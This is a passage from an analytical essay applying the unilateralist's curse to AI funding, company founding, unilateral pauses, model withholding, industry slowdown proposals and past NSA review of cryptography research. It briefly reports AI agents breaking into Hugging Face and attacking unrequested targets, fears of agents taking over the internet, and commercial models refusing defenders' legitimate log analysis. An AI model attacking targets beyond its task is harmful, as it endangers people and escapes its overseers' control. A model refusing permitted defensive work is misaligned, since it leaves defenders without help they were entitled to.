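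Another commenter was less sure and compared AI research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a very impressive model. $30 million would give a laboratory with no other money a 26% chance of success, but would add only about three percentage points for a laboratory that could already afford 200 draws. OpenAI's first donors had in theory promised up to $1 billion, so Moskovitz is probably right that the money made little difference. If so, the grant's value depended on the board seat, and very little is public about what came of it. One forum user remembered Ajeya Cotra saying that the seat had led to good changes, which a confidentiality agreement prevented her from describing.

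Christiano, one of the advisers, has since returned to OpenAI, where he led alignment research until 2021. According to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026), he was joining the boards of both the company and its non-profit, as well as the non-profit's safety and security committee.

### One button or a thousand

Eric Neyman answered Sempere on the EA Forum the day after the charge appeared there. He imagined a button that makes all mosquitoes disappear. If you and 999 other thoughtful people each have one, you should consider why nobody else has pressed theirs. If only you have one, you can't learn anything from other people's restraint, so you should just ask whether pressing it would do good. Neyman argued that Open Philanthropy was like the only person with a button in 2017, because Moskovitz was one of the only billionaires, perhaps the only one, who approached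 giving as an effective altruist. By contrast, many people could start an inflammatory campaign against AI, so anyone tempted to do so should consider why nobody has.

The arithmetic supports his claim. If pressing the button is worth −3, one person with the usual errors presses it by mistake about 0.1% of the time. If a thousand people each have a button, at least one of them presses it 74% of the time.

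The number of people who can take an action depends, however, on how narrowly the action is described. Very few could give OpenAI $30 million in exchange for a role in its governance, but many could fund a company that builds advanced AI, and OpenAI's original donors had already done so. Campaigns can also be described broadly or narrowly. Anyone can protest outside an office, but hardly anyone could run a campaign based on having worked inside OpenAI. If the funder is excused under the narrow description, a well-placed critic should be too.

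Neyman's defence is also hard to reconcile with Moskovitz's. If other donors would have replaced the money, Open Philanthropy wasn't the only one able to provide it. The two defences are consistent only if the money was replaceable but the board seat wasn't, which is roughly what Open Philanthropy believed. On that view, the grant gave Open Philanthropy a unique chance to gain influence by providing money that OpenAI would have found anyway.

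The unilateralist's curse doesn't apply to someone who is the only person able to act, but she can still be wrong. She has good reason to ask others, because a majority of independent judges would make fewer mistakes than she does, and nobody else can stop her or make up for her mistake. Sempere was wrong if he meant that the curse showed the grant was a mistake, but he was right that a funder with this much power needs outside opinions at least as much as a newcomer with a risky plan does.

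Neyman's comment was only about the grant, not the economic policy work, where many other groups could have lobbied for the same thing.

### Founding OpenAI and Anthropic

The founders of AI companies are a better test, because many people could have done what they did. When OpenAI launched in 2015, it stressed the importance of distributing AI widely. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2017 that it had disagreed, because keeping some breakthroughs secure might turn out to be important. It listed among its sources "Should AI Be Open?", an essay in which Scott Alexander had questioned OpenAI's plan. By the time Open Philanthropy made its grant to OpenAI, it was no longer aware of any clear disagreement.

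This early dispute is closely related to the curse, since giving powerful AI to more people increases the number who can each make a disastrous mistake. For a use of AI worth −2, a single user would wrongly go ahead about 2% of the time, but among 100 users, at least one would do so 90% of the time. The objection was to what OpenAI might do with its inventions, but the curse also applies to the decision to start the company, since its founders may just have been the most optimistic of the people who had considered it.

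Anthropic's founders took the dangers of AI seriously and started another AI company anyway. They have faced plenty of criticism since. Mikhail Samin, writing on LessWrong, accused Anthropic of lobbying against regulation and of being less frank about extinction with government officials than in public. He compared its appeal to idealistic recruits with the appeal OpenAI had as a non-profit, and told its employees to stop deferring to Dario Amodei on politics. But this criticism came after Anthropic was founded, while a newcomer with a risky project is warned before starting.

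Founders have to persuade investors and colleagues, but this restrains them only when they need more supporters than there are optimists, and a start-up needs few. Suppose 100 people have the money or skills to help start a company worth −1, and any ten of them are enough to start it. On average, about 16 will wrongly think the company is a good idea, and there is a 97% chance that at least ten will. If they can find one another, the company will start. If the company needed 30 supporters, the chance that enough people would make this mistake would be less than 0.1%.

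The founders of a second or third company can also answer that somebody else was already building AI. In the simplest version of the model, this would excuse them completely, because once one agent has acted, the others change nothing. But each new AI company can hire more researchers, attract more investment and put more pressure on its rivals, so a founder who thinks AI is coming anyway may still bring it sooner. The curse fits better when a company considers a step that its rivals have so far declined to take, such as handing over most of its research to AI. Their restraint is then evidence against taking the step, and the company should consider what they may know that it doesn't.

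### The backlash against Mechanize

In April 2025 Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil left Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, to found Mechanize. They planned to build simulated workplaces, tests and training data for AI, and aimed to automate the whole economy. Many effective altruists were angry. One forum user called it "broadly bad" that people from a safety-focused organisation should start a company that would speed up AI.

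Barnett wrote that a prominent effective altruist had publicly called him a "sellout and traitor". Others in the thread identified this person as Holly Elmore, who campaigns for pausing AI. Barnett said slowing AI had become a "sacred" value that many members held more firmly than the movement's own principles. Some commenters took his side. One thought that reasonable people would disagree about AI and that Barnett could sincerely call himself an effective altruist. Another pointed out that he had argued openly against slowing AI for at least two and a half years and had never claimed to support it, so he had hardly betrayed the cause.

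Much of the anger concerned Epoch's donors. Some people believed the three had used money meant for AI safety to learn things that would help them speed up AI. Barnett denied redirecting any funds and said that Mechanize had separate funding and did not plan on "meaningfully making use" of tools from his previous jobs. A critic thought the word "meaningfully" could still allow a lot of use. Barnett objected that people were treating the accusation as credible until he disproved it. He had a point, since nobody in the exchange produced evidence that he had misused anything.

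One commenter came much closer to the curse by asking whether people who benefit from safety funding owe it to the community not to take "unilateral actions" that most informed members consider harmful. The commenter thought any such duty would not be absolute, and that Mechanize's founders might be near its limits without having crossed them. So company founders did face an argument that critics of the curse say only outsiders hear. This is good evidence against the strongest version of Sempere's charge, though Mechanize's founders had less standing in the movement than Anthropic's.

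However, the curse doesn't fit Mechanize well. Its founders didn't share their critics' view that AI was very dangerous, and they may have weighed its benefits differently too. Jaime Sevilla, who stayed at Epoch as its director, said he selfishly cared about his friends and family benefiting from AI. For some of his older relatives, he wrote, it might matter a great deal whether explosive growth came in 10 years or 20. Someone who puts more weight on people alive today isn't necessarily making a mistake that a vote would correct.

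Condemnation also hinders a founder less than being refused funding hinders an applicant. The people who disapproved of Mechanize didn't control its funding, so it went ahead. If its founders had needed a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, a couple of doubtful experts might have been enough to stop them. Even if effective altruists held everyone to the same standard, it would mainly restrain people who depend on them for money.

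### Stopping alone

By late 2026 people were also arguing about whether a company should stop building AI even if others continue. On 31 October, Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, criticised a position he called "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness" (SURA). He defined it as the view that an AI company that takes the danger seriously must stop even if its rivals will carry on, that employees who take it seriously should quit even if they work on safety, and that a worried country should ban or heavily restrict AI development whatever other countries do.

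Alexander preferred a global pause, which he called Plan A, but wanted to keep Plan C as a fallback in case governments never agreed to one. Under Plan C, the companies most concerned about safety try to stay ahead of the others. Near the point of superintelligence, they pause together and use their lead, perhaps two months or six, to make their systems safe with the help of very advanced AI. They then release the result just before their careless rivals catch up. Alexander called this dangerous but couldn't think of a better plan for a world without a global pause. He complained that supporters of SURA would give up Plan C's chances for a tiny or no improvement in Plan A's.

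The curse does not support the idea that a company shouldn't stop alone. Any one company can build a dangerous system, so a company that stops has no veto over the others. In the model, companies that think a step is harmful already hold back, and whether anyone takes it depends on the most optimistic company left. If five companies could each take a step worth −1 and one of them withdraws regardless of its own estimate, the chance that at least one company takes the step falls only from 58% to 50%.

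This arithmetic helps Alexander in one respect, because it suggests that stopping achieves little by itself. Stopping would have to work mainly by influencing other people, which is why the second half of SURA matters. A company that stops and explains why is sharing information, the first remedy that Bostrom and colleagues discuss. Its explanation might lower its rivals' estimates or persuade a government to restrain them.

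Alexander could answer that stopping is itself risky, because a lone careful leader would destroy Plan C by stopping. That may be true, but it is a claim about consequences that the curse does not strengthen. A company with a unique lead is in the position of Neyman's lone button-holder. The curse also gives employees no reason not to resign, because although many people could quit, hardly any single resignation would decide what happens to the company.

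In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepted that a global pause will probably fail and that many good outcomes would come from something like Plan C, but he disputed how much the plans compete. He argued that raising public awareness and persuading companies to care about safety can each help with both plans. He also expected reasonable versions of SURA to help even Plan C, though he wasn't sure. He put the burden of proof on the builders, who he said need "a damn good reason" to keep working on something that might kill everyone.

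*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a kind of unilateral pause to which Alexander's argument mostly doesn't apply. A leading company announces that it has stopped its research on making AI more capable and moves those staff to safety and products. If other companies don't follow, it starts again. Alexander had argued that it would be easier to get companies to promise a pause on condition that others pause too. Irving doubted this, because such a promise obliges a company to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals' actions, and companies seldom do that. A company that pauses by itself can define the pause to suit its own teams and adjust the definition later to match what others do.

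A simple calculation shows what the two sides need to settle. Let a be the chance of catastrophe if the careful company keeps racing, b the chance if it stops and the others carry on, and c the chance if everyone stops. Let s be the chance that its stopping leads the others to stop. If b is greater than c, stopping reduces the risk when

s > (b − a) / (b − c)

Suppose a is 30%, b is 50% and c is 5%. The company should stop only if there is more than a 44% chance that the others will follow. If its own system is nearly as dangerous as its rivals', with a at 45%, an 11% chance is enough. Stopping is more attractive in Irving's version because the company can resume. If the company loses part of its lead in a failed pause, and this raises the original 30% risk to 35%, a 17% chance that others will follow is enough to justify pausing. These numbers are invented, but they show why people who agree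 that racing is terrible can disagree about stopping. Alexander thinks it matters a lot which company wins, while many of his critics doubt that any company can make superintelligence safe in a few months.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected to the principle behind Plan C. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik (2026) asked people to act in ways that would improve the world if everyone did the same, an idea he learned partly from Alexander's essays. He thought Plan C failed this test. Its supporters believe that AI is dangerous and that they are the good people, and conclude that they should build it first. Jingoists reason the same way about their own country, so he argued that the two plans are almost identical in practice.

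If five companies each believe that they are the safest, at least four are wrong, and each has a stake in the answer. In practice, a rule that the safest company should race will lead all five to race. Alexander can reply that one company may really be safer, and that outsiders can compare the companies' records. But that would be a reason to let outsiders, rather than the companies themselves, decide which one deserves the lead.

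Alexander replied to Buterin, and *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* by Pace (2026) quotes him at length. He repeated that he wanted a mutual pause, but said that if bargaining fails, the better side shouldn't necessarily surrender. He said he votes for the Democrats as the lesser evil, wouldn't ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army, and wouldn't want a country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs.

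Ben Pace, who had run LessWrong's Petrov Day exercises, thought these comparisons left out the most important fact, which is that the lesser evil is deadly too. In one of his own examples, a drug cartel is preparing to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens plans to do so first, arrest the cartel and restore democracy. He asked whether a government that defeats the cartel should reward the citizens or arrest them too. In another example, a company builds a dangerously addictive social network to beat a rival's and promises to stop it from killing people once everyone has joined.

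Both sets of analogies assume an answer to the disputed question, which is whether the careful company's AI would be safe. Alexander's examples suit a world in which it probably would be, since a Ukrainian victory wouldn't destroy Ukraine, while Pace's suit a world in which it probably wouldn't. Pace's citizens' militia is still a useful reminder that good intentions don't give a small group the right to impose a risk on everybody else.

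It also matters which mistake is easier to undo. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, argued that humanity is very unlikely to stop AI and then fail to restart it for an extremely long time. She compared people who worry about this to a man on fire who doesn't want anyone to put him out in case he can never get warm again. This is a strong argument for a global stop but a weaker one for a single company stopping, because a company can restart its research but can't necessarily regain a lead it has lost to rivals.

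Anthropic, the company Plan C depends on most, doesn't accept the case for stopping either. Although Amodei had called for companies to slow down together, he wrote at the end of November that stopping or pausing AI was "both infeasible and undesirable". He feared that authoritarian states would build it first. He believed it was possible to build AI safely, and said Anthropic would stop if it changed its mind about that. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) replied for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Its members favored pausing first, to gain time and show China that the pause was serious, and then trying to negotiate. They would support resuming only if China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as was safe.

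Amodei's promise to stop is less reassuring than it sounds, because Anthropic would decide when to stop using its own estimate of the danger. Relying on one's own estimate in this way is what leads to the unilateralist's curse. 80,000 Hours has a stricter test for newcomers, under which a significant minority of objectors can stop a project. Few AI companies would pass that test, though whether they would win a majority vote depends on who votes.

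Each side in this dispute has also found itself in the minority. Advocates of an immediate halt once complained of being told repeatedly that they were a minority in AI safety and that most people close to Open Philanthropy disagreed with them. By October 2026, Alexander was complaining that older members of the community scorned Plan C and that newer ones had never heard it taken seriously. Mowshowitz denied that there was any consensus for working only on a global pause. Pace found Alexander's position deeply distasteful, but he didn't want to win "because of the volume of missives" and said he wouldn't hold a lack of reply against Alexander.

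Critics who work at the companies also risk their jobs. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called a breach of trust over sensitive information. The three disputed this and accused the company of putting its interests before safety. Whichever account is right, colleagues who share their worries may now find it harder to speak, and their silence will be weaker evidence that they agree with the company.

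## Withheld AI models and calls to slow down

AI companies sometimes withhold a model or ask the whole industry to slow down. The danger they cite may be real, but restraint can also benefit them. A company that withholds a model keeps control of it, and the leading company has the least to lose if everyone agrees to slow down. In 2019, a student had the chance to overrule one of these companies and decided not to.

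### GPT-2 and its copies

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. It could write coherent paragraphs, and the full model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI wrote in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it was worried about malicious uses and would publish only a much smaller version.

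Many researchers objected. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, mention Zachary Lipton's suggestion that withholding GPT-2 was either futile or a disingenuous way to create hype. They also point out that secrecy can give a few wealthy research groups and nations disproportionate control over AI. The teaching group fast.ai noted in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) that OpenAI didn't claim to be sure of its decision. GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters as OpenAI's previous model, which took a month to train on eight graphics processors. Copying GPT-2 was therefore too expensive for most hobbyists, but not for many companies and universities.

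By June, Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, thought he had replicated GPT-2. He described in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* how he had trained a model of the same size for about a week on a cluster of chips that was more powerful than the machine OpenAI had used. He announced that he would release it, which, without OpenAI's consent, would have undone its decision to withhold GPT-2.

He had believed that the public needed to see what such models could do, but he changed his mind after talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere. He came to think that the precedent mattered more than this particular model. He reasoned that somebody would eventually build a system that really was dangerous, and by then developers would need to be in the habit of holding back. If an outsider published a copy every time a company delayed a release for safety, companies would soon stop delaying.

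Leahy's model was much weaker than OpenAI's. Some readers judged it worse than the small version OpenAI had already published and called his restraint purely symbolic. He answered in an *Addendum* that even a poor model might help someone create a better one, and that releasing it would undermine his message in any case. However, he had published his code and instructions for assembling the training text, so anyone with enough hardware could repeat his work.

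One reader suspected that Leahy listened because the people asking him were polite and high-status, and that he would have released the model out of spite if strangers had made the same arguments rudely. That may be true, but Leahy also published his reasons, so others could judge them without knowing who had persuaded him.

Unlike Leahy, two master's students released their own copy of GPT-2 that August. They had made it with no previous experience in language modelling. *OpenGPT-2* argued that an overwhelming number of people could do the same, and that large models were the best available tool for countering machine-written text. With so many people able to copy GPT-2, one refusal could do little to keep it secret, so the value of Leahy's decision depended on whether it encouraged others to hold back later.

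OpenAI published the full model on 5 November, 264 days after announcing it. Other groups had released larger models by then, but OpenAI wanted to complete its test of releasing a model in stages and to help people detect text that GPT-2 had written. It had found no strong evidence of misuse. Critics could take that finding as proof that the fuss had been unnecessary, and OpenAI could call the episode a rehearsal with little at stake. The episode is weak evidence that OpenAI was protecting its lead, since the company had no product based on GPT-2 and gave the model away within nine months, though it did get a lot of publicity.

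Leahy did not conclude that outsiders should leave large models to companies. He went on to help found EleutherAI, which Open Source Initiative's *When hackers take on AI* describes as a grassroots collective working on open-source AI research. EleutherAI built and published large language models. Leahy later founded Conjecture, an AI safety company.

### Whom withholding delays

In April 2026, Anthropic faced a harder version of OpenAI's decision with Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It gave access to a limited group, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so they could repair important software before similar models became common. These organisations maintain much of the software that everyone else relies on, so it made sense to start with them. But they also include some of the world's richest companies,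 and Amazon and Google are investors in Anthropic. Small firms outside the group had to defend their own systems without access to the model.

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, works out when an arrangement like this backfires. In the model, a company has an AI system that could help both attackers and defenders. If the company withholds it, both groups look for a substitute, which they might build, steal or get from a rival. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies, find one at a constant rate λS per year, and ordinary defenders at a rate λD, so the average wait is 1/λ years. The chance that a group still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). If the system is worth q to a group that can use it, releasing it immediately raises that group's expected capability after t years by

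q × e^(−λt)

Release therefore adds more to whichever group would otherwise have waited longer. In Commey's illustrative figures, attackers wait 1.05 years on average for a substitute and defenders wait 1.43. After one year, release has added 0.39q to the attackers and 0.50q to the defenders, because the attackers would probably have found a substitute anyway. If the system is equally useful to both groups, withholding it sets defenders back more whenever attackers find substitutes faster. In another of Commey's examples, defenders find substitutes much faster, and release adds 3.7 times as much to the attackers as to the defenders.

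This doesn't settle whether to release the system. Petty criminals who could never have built or stolen a substitute gain almost the full q from a release. The company can't recall copies people have already downloaded. The system may also be more useful for attack than for defence. If it is five times as useful to attackers, release can help them more than it helps defenders, even when attackers find substitutes four times as fast.

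Anthropic's plan for Mythos Preview resembled what Commey calls a defender-first window, in which chosen defenders get the system early, although in Commey's version everyone else gets it afterwards. The head start works only if the chosen defenders put their protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the general release. If defenders do this at a rate μ and the window lasts τ years, the chance of success is

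[μ / (μ + λS)] × [1 − e^(−(μ + λS)τ)]

The chance is 70% if the window is one year, defenders need about five months on average, and attackers need about a year. It falls to 11% if defenders need two years and attackers only three months, and a longer window barely helps. The length of a head start is therefore a poor measure of its value. To defend its choice, a company would have to show how quickly the recipients repaired their software and how many other people the repairs protected.

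Commey compared four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing the model with safeguards was best in 44% of them, a head start for defenders in 31%, permanent control in 18%, and publishing with minimal restrictions in 7%. These figures depend heavily on which assumptions Commey allowed, so they are not probabilities that each policy is right. With a wider range of assumptions, permanent control was best in 32% of cases and safeguarded publication in 33%. Commey also assumed throughout that publishing a model brings larger everyday benefits, such as privacy and competition, than controlling it, which favours openness. Nobody has measured how long real attackers or defenders take to find a substitute.

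Available evidence suggests that a head start may be short. Commey cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, which found in July 2026 that the best models with downloadable weights matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months in 2025. However, attackers may need longer than the current gap to put a new model to use, or less time if they can steal one.

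The break-in at Hugging Face that July showed how restrictions can delay a defender. Its staff needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but the commercial models they tried refused to process the attack commands. They finished the analysis with GLM 5.2, a Chinese model they could run on their own machines. Hugging Face still recommended keeping safeguards on commercial models, with a vetted alternative ready for emergencies. The model mainly responsible for the break-in was a research model that OpenAI had never released, so withholding a model from the public doesn't stop its developer from losing control of it.

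Commey's account of companies' incentives gives some support to people who suspect companies' motives for withholding models. A company that withholds a model keeps its subscription income, its users' data and its control over the businesses that depend on it, whether or not anyone is safer. It may therefore restrict access more than is good for society. But a company can also release a model too freely to undercut a rival or set the industry standard, leaving other people to suffer the misuse. Developers of open models have interests too, so their objections to secrecy need the same scrutiny as the arguments for it.

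### A slowdown that needs everyone

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed restraint on a much larger scale in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). His reasons were that AI had started to speed up the development of its own successors, and that the agents that broke into Hugging Face had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet.

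He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each leading company, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and that governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. Companies would keep training new models but take enough time to make them safe. He thought a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous behaviour from the weaker models of the time. He argued that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), the four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

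An agreement between companies was the legally difficult part. Sandberg's preferred remedy for the curse was to decide jointly, but competition law may forbid joint decisions between business rivals. Firms that agree to improve their products more slowly look much like a cartel, as did the mafia bosses described by Bostrom and colleagues.

Amodei therefore asked the US government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that the companies needn't wait for an exemption before starting work. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reported that four chatbot subscribers sued the companies six days after the essay appeared. They argued that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down, which would make subscriptions less valuable, and sought to represent other subscribers across the country.

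The plaintiffs' evidence, as Huamani describes it, was mostly public. It included the essay, the favourable replies from the other companies' leaders, and the July statement in which staff mentioned the pressure not to slow down unilaterally. The plaintiffs may find it hard to prove a deal, because executives can publicly agree that their industry should slow down without promising one another anything. They did not object to a company slowing down alone, or to companies asking for regulation or an exemption. Their lawyer warned that AI "could kill us all" if powerful companies controlled its safety through private agreements.

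Under the plaintiffs' position, a worried company may slow down by itself, but the dispute over unilateral pauses showed that this could give the lead to a less careful rival. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, calls this a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage.

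### Whether to allow an agreement

Congress had already begun to consider a more limited exemption. In July, Senators Banks and Schiff introduced a bill to let AI companies share information about threats (Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*). Sharing a warning about an attack is much easier to defend than agreeing on how fast to improve a product. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported another attempt to pass an exemption, but Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would exempt such powerful companies.

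The Trump administration was also hostile, though its members disagreed about the companies' motives. President Trump wondered why the companies' leaders would want regulation that he thought could bankrupt them. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said by contrast that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption wanted barriers that would "insulate their incumbency from challenge" (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He was giving his personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic.

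Antitrust specialists were less dismissive of cooperation. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked experts from across the political spectrum whether companies that agreed to slow down for safety needed special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from regulators would help. Some suggested that the companies use an existing procedure to ask the Justice Department whether it would object to a specific plan. Others thought courts could handle honest cooperation with their usual approach of weighing an agreement's effects on competition.

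One expert doubted that courts could count safety in an agreement's favour, citing the Supreme Court's 1978 decision against the National Society of Professional Engineers. The society had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price, arguing that cheap engineering was dangerous, and the Court rejected that defence. Another expert warned of a long history of industries using safety as a cover for standards that restrict competition. The Chamber chose the experts and published their answers anonymously, so the answers show a range of informed opinion but not what the profession as a whole thinks.

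The lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, likewise argued that existing law leaves companies more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. If he is right, companies could compare what they know about a danger without a broad exemption. Even a generous American waiver would leave a problem in Europe, because the EU abolished individual exemptions in 2004 (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*).

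### Sincere alarm and commercial advantage

The least charitable reading is that the leading companies want legal permission to stop competing. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the companies as seeking a broad exemption, not just the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay. Amodei also wrote that coordination would give companies time for safety work without sacrificing their commercial advantage. This makes the plan easier for companies to accept, but one would also expect it from a leading company trying to keep its position.

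Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to his commercial ambitions. Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it, and the company was still preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf argues that the proposals all benefit Anthropic, partly because they would require other companies to do testing and auditing that it already does.

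There is also evidence that the calls for a slowdown were sincere. Martin notes that AI companies' shares fell after the calls, and that Altman said safety concerns would delay OpenAI's own share sale. Amodei's fears followed a real break-in, and people with no stake in Anthropic shared many of them. A sincere company would have good reason to want its rivals to slow down at the same time, so asking for an agreement isn't in itself a sign of bad faith.

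A slowdown could help or hurt the leading company, depending on its design. Suppose one company is two months ahead of another and both are improving at the same speed. If both slow to a third of that speed, the follower will need six months to reach the leader's present position. The leader gains more time to sell the better product, even though its technical advantage hasn't grown. But if only the leader has to slow down, the follower catches up in three months.

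A rule that restrained only the most capable models could therefore help smaller companies, at least until they reached the same limit. Requiring expensive tests and audits of everyone would hurt them, because a large company can spread the cost over many more customers. Mills reports that critics suspect the proposals would protect the leading companies from smaller rivals. Amodei's outline isn't detailed enough to show whether they are right, and a company can sincerely want a slowdown while lobbying for the version that suits it best.

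The outside evaluators raise a similar problem. Amodei compares them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks, but Karpf replies that bank supervision works because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earned a fifth as much as the Anthropic employees at the next desks, he expects they would eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic.

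## Cryptography and computer security

Nobody can yet say whether the AI companies' calls for restraint were justified. Cryptographers and security researchers have had a similar argument for much longer, and in some cases we can compare what an established body feared with what happened after an outsider published.

### The National Security Agency and the academics

Governments did almost all serious work on codes until 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published a way for two people to agree on a secret key even if others are listening. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, accepted that the two had seen no classified material but, according to its internal history, regarded their technique as classified (Corrigan-Gibbs, 2014).

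In July 1977 an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer, giving only his home address, wrote to the engineering society that published Hellman's papers. He warned that the society and its authors might be breaking arms export law. Hellman's group was due to speak at one of the society's conferences that October. Stanford's lawyer thought the talks were legal, but told Hellman that the university couldn't go to jail for him if he were convicted. Hellman presented his two students' work himself, because a long court case would have been harder on them. The government took no action.

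Hellman had already asked the objectors at the NSA which topics he should avoid, but they wouldn't tell him. A Senate committee later found that Meyer had written on his own initiative, which would make the warning against publishing a unilateral act too.

George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee, had less room to refuse. His university applied for a patent on his encryption device in October 1977. Six months later the Patent Office ordered him to keep it secret or face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes the order as giving no reasons, no end date and no way to appeal. After public protests, the government withdrew the order in June 1978.

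The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, called the order a bureaucratic error by middle managers, since the material was already in print. The House Committee on Government Operations (1980), in *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas*, rejected this excuse because the law makes the head of an agency responsible for such orders. Inman had personally approved another order, on a voice scrambler invented in Seattle. His reviewers had disagreed about that one, and he said that in cases of doubt "we should err on the side of national security". Under that rule, one worried reviewer can suppress an invention, which is the veto case of the unilateralist's curse.

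### What the NSA feared

The NSA's case was better than Meyer's letter suggests. Wallerstein reports that the agency feared foreign governments would adopt codes it couldn't break, or notice weaknesses in the ones they had. Published research might also expose American codes, and cipher machines stay in use for decades. Inman said in 1979 that stopping outside research would be a disservice to everyone. He wanted the government to bear the burden of proof for any restriction and to get a court's approval. He also told Congress that its intelligence committee had seen documented cases in which the country had lost vital information because of publication, but he couldn't describe them in public.

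Outsiders therefore had to take the most important evidence on trust, and the NSA had interests of its own, since secrecy helped it read other countries' messages. An official at the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funded much of the academic research, wrote after a 1977 meeting that the NSA also seemed to want to keep control of the field and monopolise its expertise, though he called this a strictly personal view. He agreed to let the NSA review grant proposals, but refused to accept reviews of the form "Don't support this but I can't tell you why". Applicants to the Long-Term Future Fund complained of much the same thing 45 years later.

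The NSA also damaged its credibility. In 1979 Inman said it was "totally false" that the agency had tampered with a new encryption standard to weaken it. Corrigan-Gibbs calls this misleading at best, because declassified documents show that the NSA had pressed IBM, the designer, to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48. They settled on 56, and banks used the standard widely. Each bit removed halves the number of keys an attacker has to try, so cutting 8 bits made an exhaustive search 256 times easier.

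### Voluntary review

In 1980 the American Council on Education set up the Public Cryptography Study Group, whose nine members included mathematicians, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. It rejected compulsory review, partly because members without security clearance couldn't judge how much secrecy was necessary. In 1981 it recommended a trial of voluntary review. Authors would send papers to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal, and the NSA would return them promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes it wanted. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Authors could publish even if the NSA or the committee objected.

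Only Davida dissented. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applies directly to real systems, that a voluntary scheme might lead to a compulsory one, and that the NSA could cite the group's report as proof that controls were necessary. His fear of a compulsory scheme was reasonable, since Inman had said he wanted powers like those in the Atomic Energy Act, which the government had just used to try to stop a magazine from explaining the hydrogen bomb. The House committee, which shared some of Davida's unease, complained that the group's public members were accepting "unnameable threats" on faith, and that nobody had shown them a Justice Department opinion that the existing export rules were unconstitutional when applied to scientists' ideas.

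The scheme was mild. By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and objected to two, and it settled both cases with the authors. This is close to what Bostrom and colleagues recommend, because authors learned what an informed objector thought before they published. The scheme worked partly because the field had only a few dozen researchers and the reviewer knew the subject. The NSA still worried that one "blockbuster" paper might get through. Review lasted about a decade and then, Inman recalled, "fell apart" as people found more uses for cryptography.

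The NSA had more lasting influence through grants and technical standards. In 1980 it offered to replace the NSF as the funder of work by Leonard Adleman, a co-inventor of the RSA encryption system. Adleman refused because he feared the NSA would classify his results, and the NSF eventually paid. According to the agency's history, an earlier proposal by his colleague Ronald Rivest was so vague that reviewers "did not spot the threat". Rivest used that grant to develop RSA, which Corrigan-Gibbs says secures most encrypted internet traffic. A sharper reviewer might have tried to stop the research, and the public would probably never have known.

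### Whether the fears came true

Inman later said that the harm was smaller than he had expected. Foreign governments and companies adopted the academics' ideas slowly, so less of their traffic became unreadable. His admission is more credible because he had reason to defend his old warnings, but only people with access to secret records could check it. He also came to think that weak civilian security was a serious danger, citing the theft of design information for the F-35 fighter jet. He said that if he faced the same decision again, he would ask how soon the researchers could make good encryption available.

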